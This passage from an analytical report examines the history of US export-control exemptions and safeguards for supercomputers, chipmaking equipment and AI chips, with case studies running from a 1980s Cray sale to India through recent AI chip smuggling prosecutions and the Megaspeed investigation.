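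Privacy rules can prevent a laboratory from using a data centre abroad. KAUST wants to improve the diagnosis of rare diseases in the Saudi population, and its researchers would need patient records to do this. If a hospital or regulator requires those records to stay in the country, the researchers could not use cheap computing in Finland to analyse them. A provider with a data centre in Saudi Arabia could solve this problem, but it would need licensed chips there.

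Building local skills is a weaker argument for owning a computer rather than renting one. KAUST's data science workshops attracted more than 5,000 registrations, about 40% of them from within Saudi Arabia, according to Lee, but the university could teach the same lessons on rented computers. However, a centre with its own machine also needs engineers who can adapt scientific programs to it, and other local researchers can ask them for help.

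Dependence is harder to avoid. A university that owns its chips can keep using them if relations with the United States deteriorate, though it may struggle to get spare parts. If it rents them, the provider can cut off access much sooner. American officials may prefer renting for this reason, but it also gives foreign universities cause to worry.

The supply of rented computing time also depends on chip exports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told server manufacturers to stop shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia after BIS issued its new rule. One provider in Singapore was already losing its financing. The reported disruption affected commercial data centres, and it is unclear how many universities. A Thai university that can't get chips may now find that local providers can't either, and have to rent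 from an American company or send its data abroad.

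## The record of earlier exemptions for supercomputers and chip factories

The United States has tried several ways of selling powerful computing equipment abroad while keeping some control over its use. In the 1980s it sold India a supercomputer and had someone monitor access to it. In the 1990s it let exporters decide which foreign buyers were civilian. From 2007 it exempted selected factories in China from individual licences. The Indian sale was approved individually, so it is evidence about on-site safeguards, not exemptions. All three cases are useful because the Data Center VEU left no public results to judge.

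### A weather computer in New Delhi

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the only countries that made supercomputers, agreed on a plan to control their export. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes the plan as informal guidelines and talks between manufacturers and officials. The plan worked well at first because the machines were few, large and dependent on long-term support from their makers, which made them hard to acquire or use in secret.

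India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (Christian Science Monitor, December 1986) reported that a supercomputer could produce a 10-day forecast in five hours, while weaker computers took more than 150 hours. American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use the machine to design weapons.

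In October 1987, India settled for a one-processor Cray XMP-14 after asking for a two-processor model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The government signed the contract on May 5, 1988, a minister told the Rajya Sabha (1988), the upper house of India's parliament. The National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) inaugurated the machine in March 1989.

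Neither government published the safeguards, and accounts of them differ somewhat. The Monitor reported that the United States had dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India considered an insult to its sovereignty. But Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* states that the machine was under direct US security until 1994, and Geospatial World describes a US-appointed gatekeeper who monitored who came in and what they ran. The final agreement may have been stricter than the tentative one, or the gatekeeper may have guarded the machine without operating it.

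A later template, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, shows what officials could ask of a supercomputer's owner, though India's terms may have been different:

- Security staff had to approve every user, and could inspect any program and remove it if it broke the licence conditions.
- They had to change passwords often and at unpredictable intervals.
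- The owner had to keep logs of who used the machine for at least two years.
- Nobody could run programs on it from elsewhere without US permission.
- US officials could visit at short notice to examine the software, the logs and the list of users.

The ban on remote use covered anyone who could create, load or run a program, but not someone who only entered data into an approved program, such as a bank customer making a payment. A similar distinction today separates people who rent AI chips to run their own code from people who send questions to a finished model. The regulations still require security safeguards for high-performance computers, according to CustomsMobile.

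The best evidence about the Indian safeguards is a May 1992 complaint in the Times of India that the weather centre had turned away defence engineers who wanted to make "urgent calculations" for a fighter aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Stuart Auerbach described the incident in a 1993 Washington Post article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray cited the incident as proof that the safeguards worked. The report is fairly convincing because the Indian press was attacking American "highhandedness" and had no reason to make the safeguards look good. But it shows only that one open request failed, and the newspapers would not have reported on a weapons designer who posed as a meteorologist.

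Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group in Washington, doubted that inspectors could catch such a person. In The Washington Post (1990), he pointed out that airflow calculations are basically the same for an aircraft as for a missile. Nuclear fusion research can likewise use the same computations as hydrogen bomb design. He also thought the cost of several inspections a year would soon exceed the profit on a small sale, such as a $400,000 upgrade for a Brazilian aircraft maker. That cost matters much less for a data centre worth billions of dollars. Identifying a calculation is still difficult, although a centre that runs only weather forecasts is easier to police than a university where everyone runs different programs.

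The safeguards also kept some scientists from using the approved Cray in New Delhi. India's space agency needed to turn raw radar signals into images, and its own computer took 12 to 18 hours to process a single scene recorded from an aircraft. According to Geospatial World, the gatekeeper's strict watch effectively ruled out the agency's use of the Cray. American officials had a reason for caution, because the agency also built rockets.

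India ordered a second, $10 million Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Officials in Washington argued for two years about its safeguards, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. By then Indian scientists had built their own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small processors. Auerbach reported that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered, that it cost $350,000, and that its 14 buyers included two research institutes in Russia. An official at the US Chamber of Commerce called the lost sale "a horror story". Milhollin called it a vindication, because India had been forced to do the work itself.

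The Param was a weaker substitute than those figures suggest. Users had to adapt their programs to it, and an engineer who had helped move the weather centre's software said the machine gave inexact results. He had since joined Cray's parent company, and the head of the Param programme disputed his account. But Martin and Raghuram reported that India's main nuclear research centre, which had its own supercomputers, was also planning to buy a Cray by 1996. The refusal seems to have delayed India and lost Cray a customer. Johnston reports that supporters of strict controls thought the delay had also slowed India's nuclear weapons work.

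Like a modern data centre, the weather centre had a fixed address, a vetted operator and records of use. But it was far easier to watch, because it had one computer with one processor and a single approved purpose. Even then, the United States apparently needed someone on site for about five years. A commercial data centre may have thousands of customers whose programs its own staff never see.

### Computers in Russian nuclear laboratories

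By the mid-1990s ordinary computers were catching up with older supercomputers, and American manufacturers complained that licensing was costing them sales. The Clinton administration announced looser rules in October 1995. For countries that worried officials, including Russia, China, India and Israel, exporters could ship computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to civilian buyers without a licence. The limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and those involved in weapons proliferation, and the exporter decided which category a buyer belonged to.

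In autumn 1996 the Californian company Silicon Graphics relied on its own judgment instead of seeking a licence and shipped four supercomputers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian laboratory that designs nuclear warheads. At almost the same time, the White House turned down licence requests from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell similar machines to the same laboratory, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

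Silicon Graphics said its customer had described the work as environmental science. The company had sold to the institute under the institute's formal name and said it did not realise that this was the weapons laboratory. But Johnston points out that a Commerce Department handbook listed the institute as a nuclear weapons facility, and that the institute's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. American officials learned of the sale in February 1997 because Russia's atomic energy minister boasted about it.

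The exporters were fined later, but the fines did not bring the computers back. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines, plus $182,000 to settle civil charges that also covered other exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced. In July 1998 a judge fined an IBM subsidiary $8.5 million for exporting computers to Arzamas-16, another Russian weapons laboratory, according to the bureau's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998).

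These cases are strong evidence against letting exporters identify safe buyers on their own. They are much weaker evidence about exempting a facility that officials have examined, because nobody in government reviewed Chelyabinsk-70 before Silicon Graphics shipped to it, and when officials did review the laboratory, they refused.

### What the checks after shipment found

Congress responded with a defence law in November 1997 that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in the countries of concern. The department and other agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived, licensed or not.

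The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the results in *Export Controls* (1999). Between February 1998 and March 1999, officials let 828 of 938 proposed exports go ahead and required a licence for 101. They approved 16 of the 101 licence applications, denied six and returned the other 79 without a decision, often because the exporter had missed a deadline for more information or the buyer had changed or cancelled the order.

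Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received American computers without a licence. Four concerned buyers in China, where reviewers feared that universities and telecommunications companies would pass machines to the military. Another four concerned buyers in India, which the United States had sanctioned after nuclear tests. Some of the nine therefore reflect a change in policy since the first sale, and the exporter had not necessarily made a mistake.

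The checks after shipment were very uneven. GAO gave the following figures for the 390 computers that exporters sent to the countries of concern in the law's first year.

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
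| Other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China had refused all visits to check exported computers until June 1998, when it agreed to allow them under certain conditions. That ruled out checks on 105 computers that had arrived earlier. Another 82 arrived after the agreement but without a Chinese government certificate, which exporters did not yet have to obtain. Requests to visit the remaining three were pending. The Commerce Department thought it futile to ask to see the older machines.

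The department reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable. This is almost no evidence of compliance in China, because even if half the computers there had gone to unauthorised users, one visit to a randomly chosen machine would have had a 50% chance of finding no problem.

The results from other countries are more informative, because officials checked 103 of 199 machines. If ten of the 199 had gone missing and officials had picked machines at random, the chance of checking none of those ten would have been below one in a thousand. But officials did not pick at random, and an unfinished check, not counted among the 104, had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Commerce disclosed the case and opened an investigation. Even so, diversion outside China was probably uncommon, at least in the sense of computers leaving their approved owners.

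Misuse by an approved owner was harder to detect. Inspectors recorded the serial number, asked who had remote access and looked for signs of military work. They usually travelled in pairs and visited one or more countries in two or three weeks. In testimony published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2000), GAO said these visits helped to detect and deter the physical removal of computers but did not verify what people used them for.

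The Commerce Department objected that the mandatory checks took staff away from investigations, and predicted that the checks would soon become impossible as computers grew cheaper and faster. GAO replied that the department could not name one other check it had missed as a result. The government raised its limits anyway in July 1999, to 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 6,500 for military ones. GAO's 2004 review, *Export Controls*, found that the department had approved 26,340 licences for dual-use goods in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 but had checked few of them after shipment.

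These visits would be more efficient at a modern data centre because one trip can cover thousands of chips, whereas the 1998 inspectors often had to travel to a different organisation for each computer. But a refusal like the one in China would be just as much of a problem today, however large the site.

### Validated end users in China

The United States opened its VEU programme for China in June 2007, hoping to spend less time on companies with a long record of licensed civilian trade and more on buyers it knew less well.

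The application process was much like the one BIS later set up for data centres. The departments on the review committee had to vote unanimously to grant approval, but a majority could withdraw the approval. An ordinary licence generally lasted two years, but VEU status had no expiry date.

Once approved, a company had to keep records and meet conditions that the government did not publish. These could include screening its customers or limiting the kind of chips it made with American equipment. The department planned to do a paper review of each company every six months, and to visit if the review committee thought it necessary.

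It approved the first five companies in October 2007:

- Applied Materials China, a subsidiary of the American equipment maker
- Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced chipmaker
- Shanghai Hua Hong NEC Electronics, another chipmaker
- BHA Aerocomposite Parts, which made aircraft parts
- National Semiconductor, a chip company.

Together, the companies had received 18% of licensed US exports to China by value in 2006. Officials did not visit any of them before approval, saying they already knew the companies from their long licensing history.

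Three months later, the Wisconsin Project's *In China We Trust?* (2008) argued that two of the five should never have qualified. Hua Hong NEC belonged, through a chain of companies, to China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group that made military electronics. The US Justice Department had called one of the group's other subsidiaries a procurement arm of the Chinese military, and the State Department had punished another over sales to Iran or Syria. AVIC I, a state company that built fighters and nuclear-capable bombers, owned part of BHA. The American companies Boeing and Hexcel, which owned the rest, had both paid fines in export cases.

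The Wisconsin Project said a company could easily cheat by ordering more of a controlled material than it needed and passing the surplus to a military affiliate. It said the only penalty might be the loss of the company's VEU status. The group called on the Commerce Department to suspend the programme until GAO had investigated.

The Wisconsin Project's evidence about ownership was detailed, but it did not show that either company had diverted anything. *Some China firms avoid U.S. technology transfer licenses*, a news story copied by Infowarrior, reported that Boeing and Hexcel said they were confident that BHA had no ties to the Chinese military and did only civilian work. One of the Wisconsin Project's examples also counts against ordinary licences, which are reviewed shipment by shipment. In the early 1990s, the Commerce Department licensed chipmaking and microwave equipment for a subsidiary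 of China Electronics Corporation that later exported an air surveillance radar to Iran, though it is unclear whether the American equipment helped to make the radar.

SMIC was not one of the two companies the Wisconsin Project named. In December 2020, 13 years after SMIC's approval, BIS put it on the Entity List, citing its dealings with China's military industry. The listing doesn't show that the original decision was wrong, but it supports the worry that a favourable review can go out of date, and shows how hard it is to predict which company will cause concern.

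### Whether the United States could inspect them

GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) examined the programme after its first year and focused on site visits, which the Commerce Department had called critical. The companies had promised to admit American officials, but in October 2007, the month of the first approvals, China's Ministry of Commerce forbade organisations in China to host foreign officials for export control inquiries without its permission. It also asked the United States not to approve any more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms.

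The US and Chinese governments had no agreement designed for VEU companies. The Commerce Department planned to rely on a 2004 agreement, which covered ordinary licences and required a statement from the Chinese ministry for each shipment. The VEU rules did not require these statements, so in April 2008 the department asked the companies to obtain them voluntarily. The department requested one visit, which the two governments then postponed while they negotiated.

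The Commerce Department's procedures for choosing which companies to visit were still in draft in September 2008. When GAO staff went to China in March 2008, the American export control officer in Beijing told them she knew of no procedures for carrying out a visit.

By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment or materials had received anything under the VEU programme. Those shipments made up about 6% of exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and licences covered the rest. One company was still updating its administrative systems, and another blamed an industry slowdown. A third said that some suppliers preferred to use their existing licences to avoid the extra Chinese paperwork. Two companies said that VEU status made long-term planning easier. The hoped-for gain in security was doubtful, because licence applications were rising every year and processing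 them might take up any time saved.

GAO recommended that the Commerce Department suspend the programme until it had an agreement on visits and procedures for making them. The department refused. It said that the report's basic premise was incorrect because officials could already inspect under the 2004 agreement, and that it was negotiating a new one only because the existing paperwork was cumbersome. It also argued that it had general procedures and needed to plan each visit individually. In December 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (2008) again defended the programme, saying that it gave nobody access to "strategic military equipment".

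The department had a reasonable case that the law allowed a way to carry out inspections, but GAO made the stronger case on whether anyone was using it. The department also asked GAO not to call the companies "trusted", saying it had screened them rigorously and did not rely on trust. GAO replied that department officials had used the word themselves, including in testimony to Congress that April.

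This record cannot be compared with that of ordinary licences. From 2002 to 2007, the department approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials for China, and 903 of them required a check after shipment. The department would not let GAO publish how many checks it made because it said the figures would help violators. Neither system therefore has a public inspection record from those years good enough to show that diversion was rare.

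Chip factories and data centres can both do work for a forbidden customer without moving any machines, so officials have to examine the customers as well as count equipment. The host country matters more. The Data Center VEU excluded China and required assurances from the host government, which addressed the main weakness GAO had found. Those terms would have helped only if the government kept its word when inspectors asked to visit.

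### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

The most valuable VEU authorisations went to foreign companies with chip factories in China. When BIS restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix temporary permission to keep supplying their factories there. A year later it widened their VEU status so that Samsung's memory-chip plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi could receive nearly all the American equipment they needed without individual licences and with no expiry date. The main exception was equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, obtained VEU status for its factory in Nanjing in 2024.

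BIS ended these privileges in 2025. A Federal Register notice of September 2 removed the Samsung and SK Hynix companies from the VEU list, along with a former Intel factory in Dalian that SK Hynix had taken over. The removals took effect 120 days later, on December 31. The US government told TSMC separately that its status would end on the same date.

BIS objected to the exemption itself, which it called a loophole, but did not accuse the factories of diverting equipment or breaking its terms. It said it would license the goods the companies needed to run their existing factories, but did not intend to let them add capacity or install better technology. All three companies had annual licences by the beginning of 2026, so shipments could continue for a year at a time.

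We can therefore infer little from the removals about whether the factories were secure. There is no public record of how often American officials visited the factories or what they found, and without such a record, the absence of known diversion is weak evidence that they were secure. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC were probably easier to trust than the Chinese-owned companies approved in 2007, since all three depend on American suppliers for their much larger operations elsewhere.

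BIS withdrew VEU status from some of the world's most important chipmakers without alleging any misconduct, so a data centre operator could hesitate to pay for expensive security in return for similar status.

BIS also kept more leverage over these factories than it would have over a data centre, because chipmaking equipment needs a steady supply of parts and maintenance, much of it American. A factory that loses its permission soon has trouble operating, while installed AI chips can run for years without another shipment.

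## Where smuggled chips have leaked from

Smugglers moved AI chips to China in large numbers in 2024 and 2025, and American prosecutors have described some of the routes. These cases are more direct evidence about data centres than chip factories and weather computers are. Most of the prosecutions concern shell companies and small sellers that could not have passed a serious review. But Megaspeed, a Singapore company that ran real data centres, accounts for more than a third of the computing power in the known allegations. Investigators have not said publicly what happened to its chips.

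### How many chips reached China

Analysts usually count smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The most recent estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

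Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to about 530,000 to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave about 700,000.

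The weakest assumption in the first estimate is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists notice. Epoch AI used a central value of 25%, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. If 200,000 of the H100-equivalents in the known allegations really reached China, the total smuggled would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and two million at 10%.

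Epoch AI took much of the method for its second estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips. Erich Grunewald, one of the two analysts behind CNAS's overall estimate for 2024, works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another research group. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended that estimate to 2025.

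| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | What sellers claim about their stock and sales |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | That 2025 can be projected from the 2024 figure |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | The share of smuggling that comes to light |

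The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are based partly on one another and on much of the same journalism, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the two largest smuggling allegations, the hardware cost roughly $15,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent. If smuggled AI servers at those prices explained the whole gap, around 200,000 H100-equivalents would have passed through Malaysia. Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling, because two countries' customs officers often classify or date the same shipment differently.

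*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives total sales of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips from 2022 to 2025 as about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips is 3.3% of that total, with a range of 1.5% to 8%. The share of Nvidia's own output must be higher, since nearly all the chips in the known cases are Nvidia's. If Nvidia made two-thirds of the 20 million, smugglers took about 5% of its output, with a range of 2% to 12%.

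A leak of 5% overall could mean that every kind of buyer loses a few chips, or that most buyers lose none and a few exist only to smuggle. The argument for exemptions depends on something like the second being true.

### From the chip designer to the data centre

Nvidia's chips reach their users by several routes, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from resellers or from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro. Most resellers are small firms scattered around the world, and a few large distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply them. On the longest route, a chip changes hands four times before it reaches a data centre.

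Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller would divert the chips. Sellers usually know much more about their own buyers than about their buyers' buyers, so a distributor can check a reseller carefully and still not know that the reseller's next customer is a front company.

The reseller is liable too, even if it is foreign. BIS can fine it without anyone's help, but the Justice Department can't put its owner on trial without extraditing him, and investigators may need a foreign government's help to get the company's records. The legal duties therefore still apply after each resale, but they get harder to enforce each time.

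A good exemption could reduce the number of middlemen between the exporter and the data center operator. The Data Center VEU put the two in direct contact, so a smuggler who used the operator's name as cover would have risked exposure if one company called the other. The UAE list gives less protection against this tactic because it doesn't cover middlemen.

### Six prosecutions

In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department jointly announced that the Justice Department had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. Six publicly announced cases match that total if the count includes 16 people and one company.

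The best-established case comes from Operation Gatekeeper, which the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* described in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, hiding what the goods were and where they were going. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million from China to help pay for the chips, and the government seized over $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. At $35,000 each, $160 million would buy about 4,600 chips. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 that reached China.

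Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing company. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates got chips through front buyers, who claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that exporters could ship to without a licence. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

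A smaller case began in Tampa with Janford Realtor, a company that had an office address but sold no houses. The US Attorney there called it "a complete front", according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. In November 2025 the government charged four men with sending nearly $3.9 million worth of Nvidia equipment to China through Southeast Asia, according to Tampa Free Press' *Fake Florida Realty Firm At Center Of $4 Million AI Chip Smuggling*. One of them, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied the equipment from Alabama, so the case involves a reseller as well as a shell company.

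Two California cases concern small American sellers. The Department of Justice accused Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars (*Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*). On October 1, 2026, the government arrested Greg Lui, owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million through third countries. According to the Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government.

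In the largest case, announced in March 2026, the alleged leak began inside the server maker Super Micro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accuses people at the company of directing $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through buyer.

Days later the government charged three more people over servers that they allegedly planned to send to China through a company in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the would-be smugglers "failed to clear our diligence process" and got no chips from the company. If so, Nvidia's ordinary customer checks worked, though its statement doesn't rule out purchases from other sellers.

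In one of the six cases, Hsu and Hao Global admitted their crimes. The announcements of the other five report only charges. A complaint or an indictment is an accusation, though a grand jury must find probable cause before it approves an indictment.

The many small cases also add up to much less than the two big ones. Epoch AI's list of diversion allegations, which ends in 2025 and so leaves out Lui, covers roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for half of that and Megaspeed for 39%, while the other ten entries total about 30,000.

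### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began buying chips in 2023 and rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. By December 2025 it was Nvidia's largest buyer in the region, according to *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, UA.News' summary of reporting by Deutsche Welle. Megaspeed's largest customer was the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose subsidiaries had lent Megaspeed money in 2024. Renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company was generally legal at the time, so these ties alone don't show that any chip went to China.

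The main numerical evidence comes from Bloomberg, which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, and Epoch AI thinks most of them were B200s. They could have been in storage, on their way to a site or somewhere Nvidia hadn't looked. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

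The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In their November 2026 statement, the two departments announced no charges and did not say what the agents had found.

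Chips may have kept arriving after that visit. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether any of those chips have since left the country. According to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, Speedmatrix rented data centre space and could import chips without a permit. It has needed a permit to export them since July 2025, and the ministry says it never granted one.

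On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, so exporters now need licences to supply them, which officials will presumably refuse. This was 17 months after the visit to Megaspeed and about two weeks after news outlets reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of being a Chinese spy. China calls the accusation groundless, and Megaspeed says that she left in August 2025 and that it obeys US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Justice Department has not concluded whether she was a spy.

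BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that it and six other companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to the rule quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not say that Megaspeed had diverted chips. The End-User Review Committee, which made the decision, is the same group of departments that would have judged any application by Megaspeed for Data Center VEU status.

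### Assurances that there was no evidence of diversion

Nvidia said in December 2025 that its internal review of Megaspeed had found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed was owned and run entirely outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. The review's finding is hard to reconcile with the 50,000-chip gap between the two counts, unless Nvidia knew where those chips were.

Jensen Huang had gone further in earlier statements. In her opening remarks at the Senate hearing of December 3, 2026, which Hendrix transcribed, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of swearing that there was no evidence of smuggling when smuggling was already front-page news. She said that Megaspeed's chips were now "reportedly popping up illegally" in data centres, and that some had reached a project in Shanghai. No court has tested these press reports, but if they are right, Nvidia's review missed a great deal.

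Huang has since narrowed his position, conceding at the hearing that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China. In his opening statement, quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them. That claim could be true even if Megaspeed diverted all 50,000 chips. It is also close to the legal test, since Nvidia's liability depends largely on what it knew. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in smuggling cases, but it is not the focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

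Officials have also changed their tone. In 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, argued that people exaggerated the danger of smuggling. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had made a robust effort to avoid selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies". He also complained publicly that the Commerce Department had not yet blacklisted Megaspeed. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reported that Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his department had delayed despite repeated warnings. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*.

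### Would vetting have stopped the leaks?

An exemption doesn't stop smuggling by itself, because it only makes buying chips easier for those who pass the review. Vetting prevents a leak when buyers who haven't passed need a licence and officials refuse it. The table is therefore based on a stricter, hypothetical rule that every foreign data centre had to pass a review like the one for the Data Center VEU before receiving chips. The last two columns are judgments that treat untested allegations as true.

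| Case | Point of leak | Legal stage | Would the review have stopped it? | Could the recipient have passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Shell buyers in the United States | Two guilty pleas; two defendants pleaded not guilty | Mostly no, because buyers posed as domestic customers | No |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Shell buyer and reseller | Four charged (November 2025) | Probably, at the fronts in Southeast Asia | No |
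| Geng and Yang, California | Small American exporter | Two charged by complaint (2025) | Unclear | Very unlikely |
| Lui, California | Small American seller | One indicted (October 2026) | Perhaps, if officials checked the third-country buyers | Very unlikely |
| Super Micro | Server maker | Three indicted (March 2026) | Probably, if officials compared its orders with its data centre space | Unlikely |
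| Company in Thailand | Pass-through buyer | Three indicted (March 2026) | Probably | Unlikely, since Nvidia says it turned the buyers away |
| Megaspeed | Data centre operator | Criminal investigation, no charges | Perhaps, if someone compared imports with chips on site | Possibly |

The Super Micro case shows that a basic question about a buyer's building can be useful. According to the indictment, the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use the number of servers it was ordering, so it would have struggled to answer the Data Center VEU's question about computing power.

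For most of the period in these cases, though, exporters needed no licence to send chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand unless the buyer was, or belonged to, a restricted-country company. A front company there could therefore buy chips without BIS's approval. Megaspeed would have had no use for Data Center VEU status in 2024 because it could already buy chips freely. BIS closed that route in November 2026 with its new licence requirement, which will probably do more to stop such front companies than any exemption could.

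The licence requirement doesn't stop smugglers from buying chips inside the United States. A California reseller needs no export licence to sell to a Texas company, and the crime begins when someone ships the chips abroad under a false description. Even thorough vetting of data centres in Malaysia leaves this route open. Customs inspections and sellers' checks on American buyers are better suited to catching this kind of smuggling.

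In all seven cases, as prosecutors and journalists describe them, the suspects are people who bought, sold or owned the chips. None of the cases involves outsiders stealing chips from a working data centre, which is what the 24-hour guards and windowless server rooms required by the January 2025 terms protect against. The terms that would have mattered here include the review of owners and customers, the documented chain of custody and the inventory check on arrival. If Megaspeed did divert chips, for instance, it may have done so before they reached a server room.

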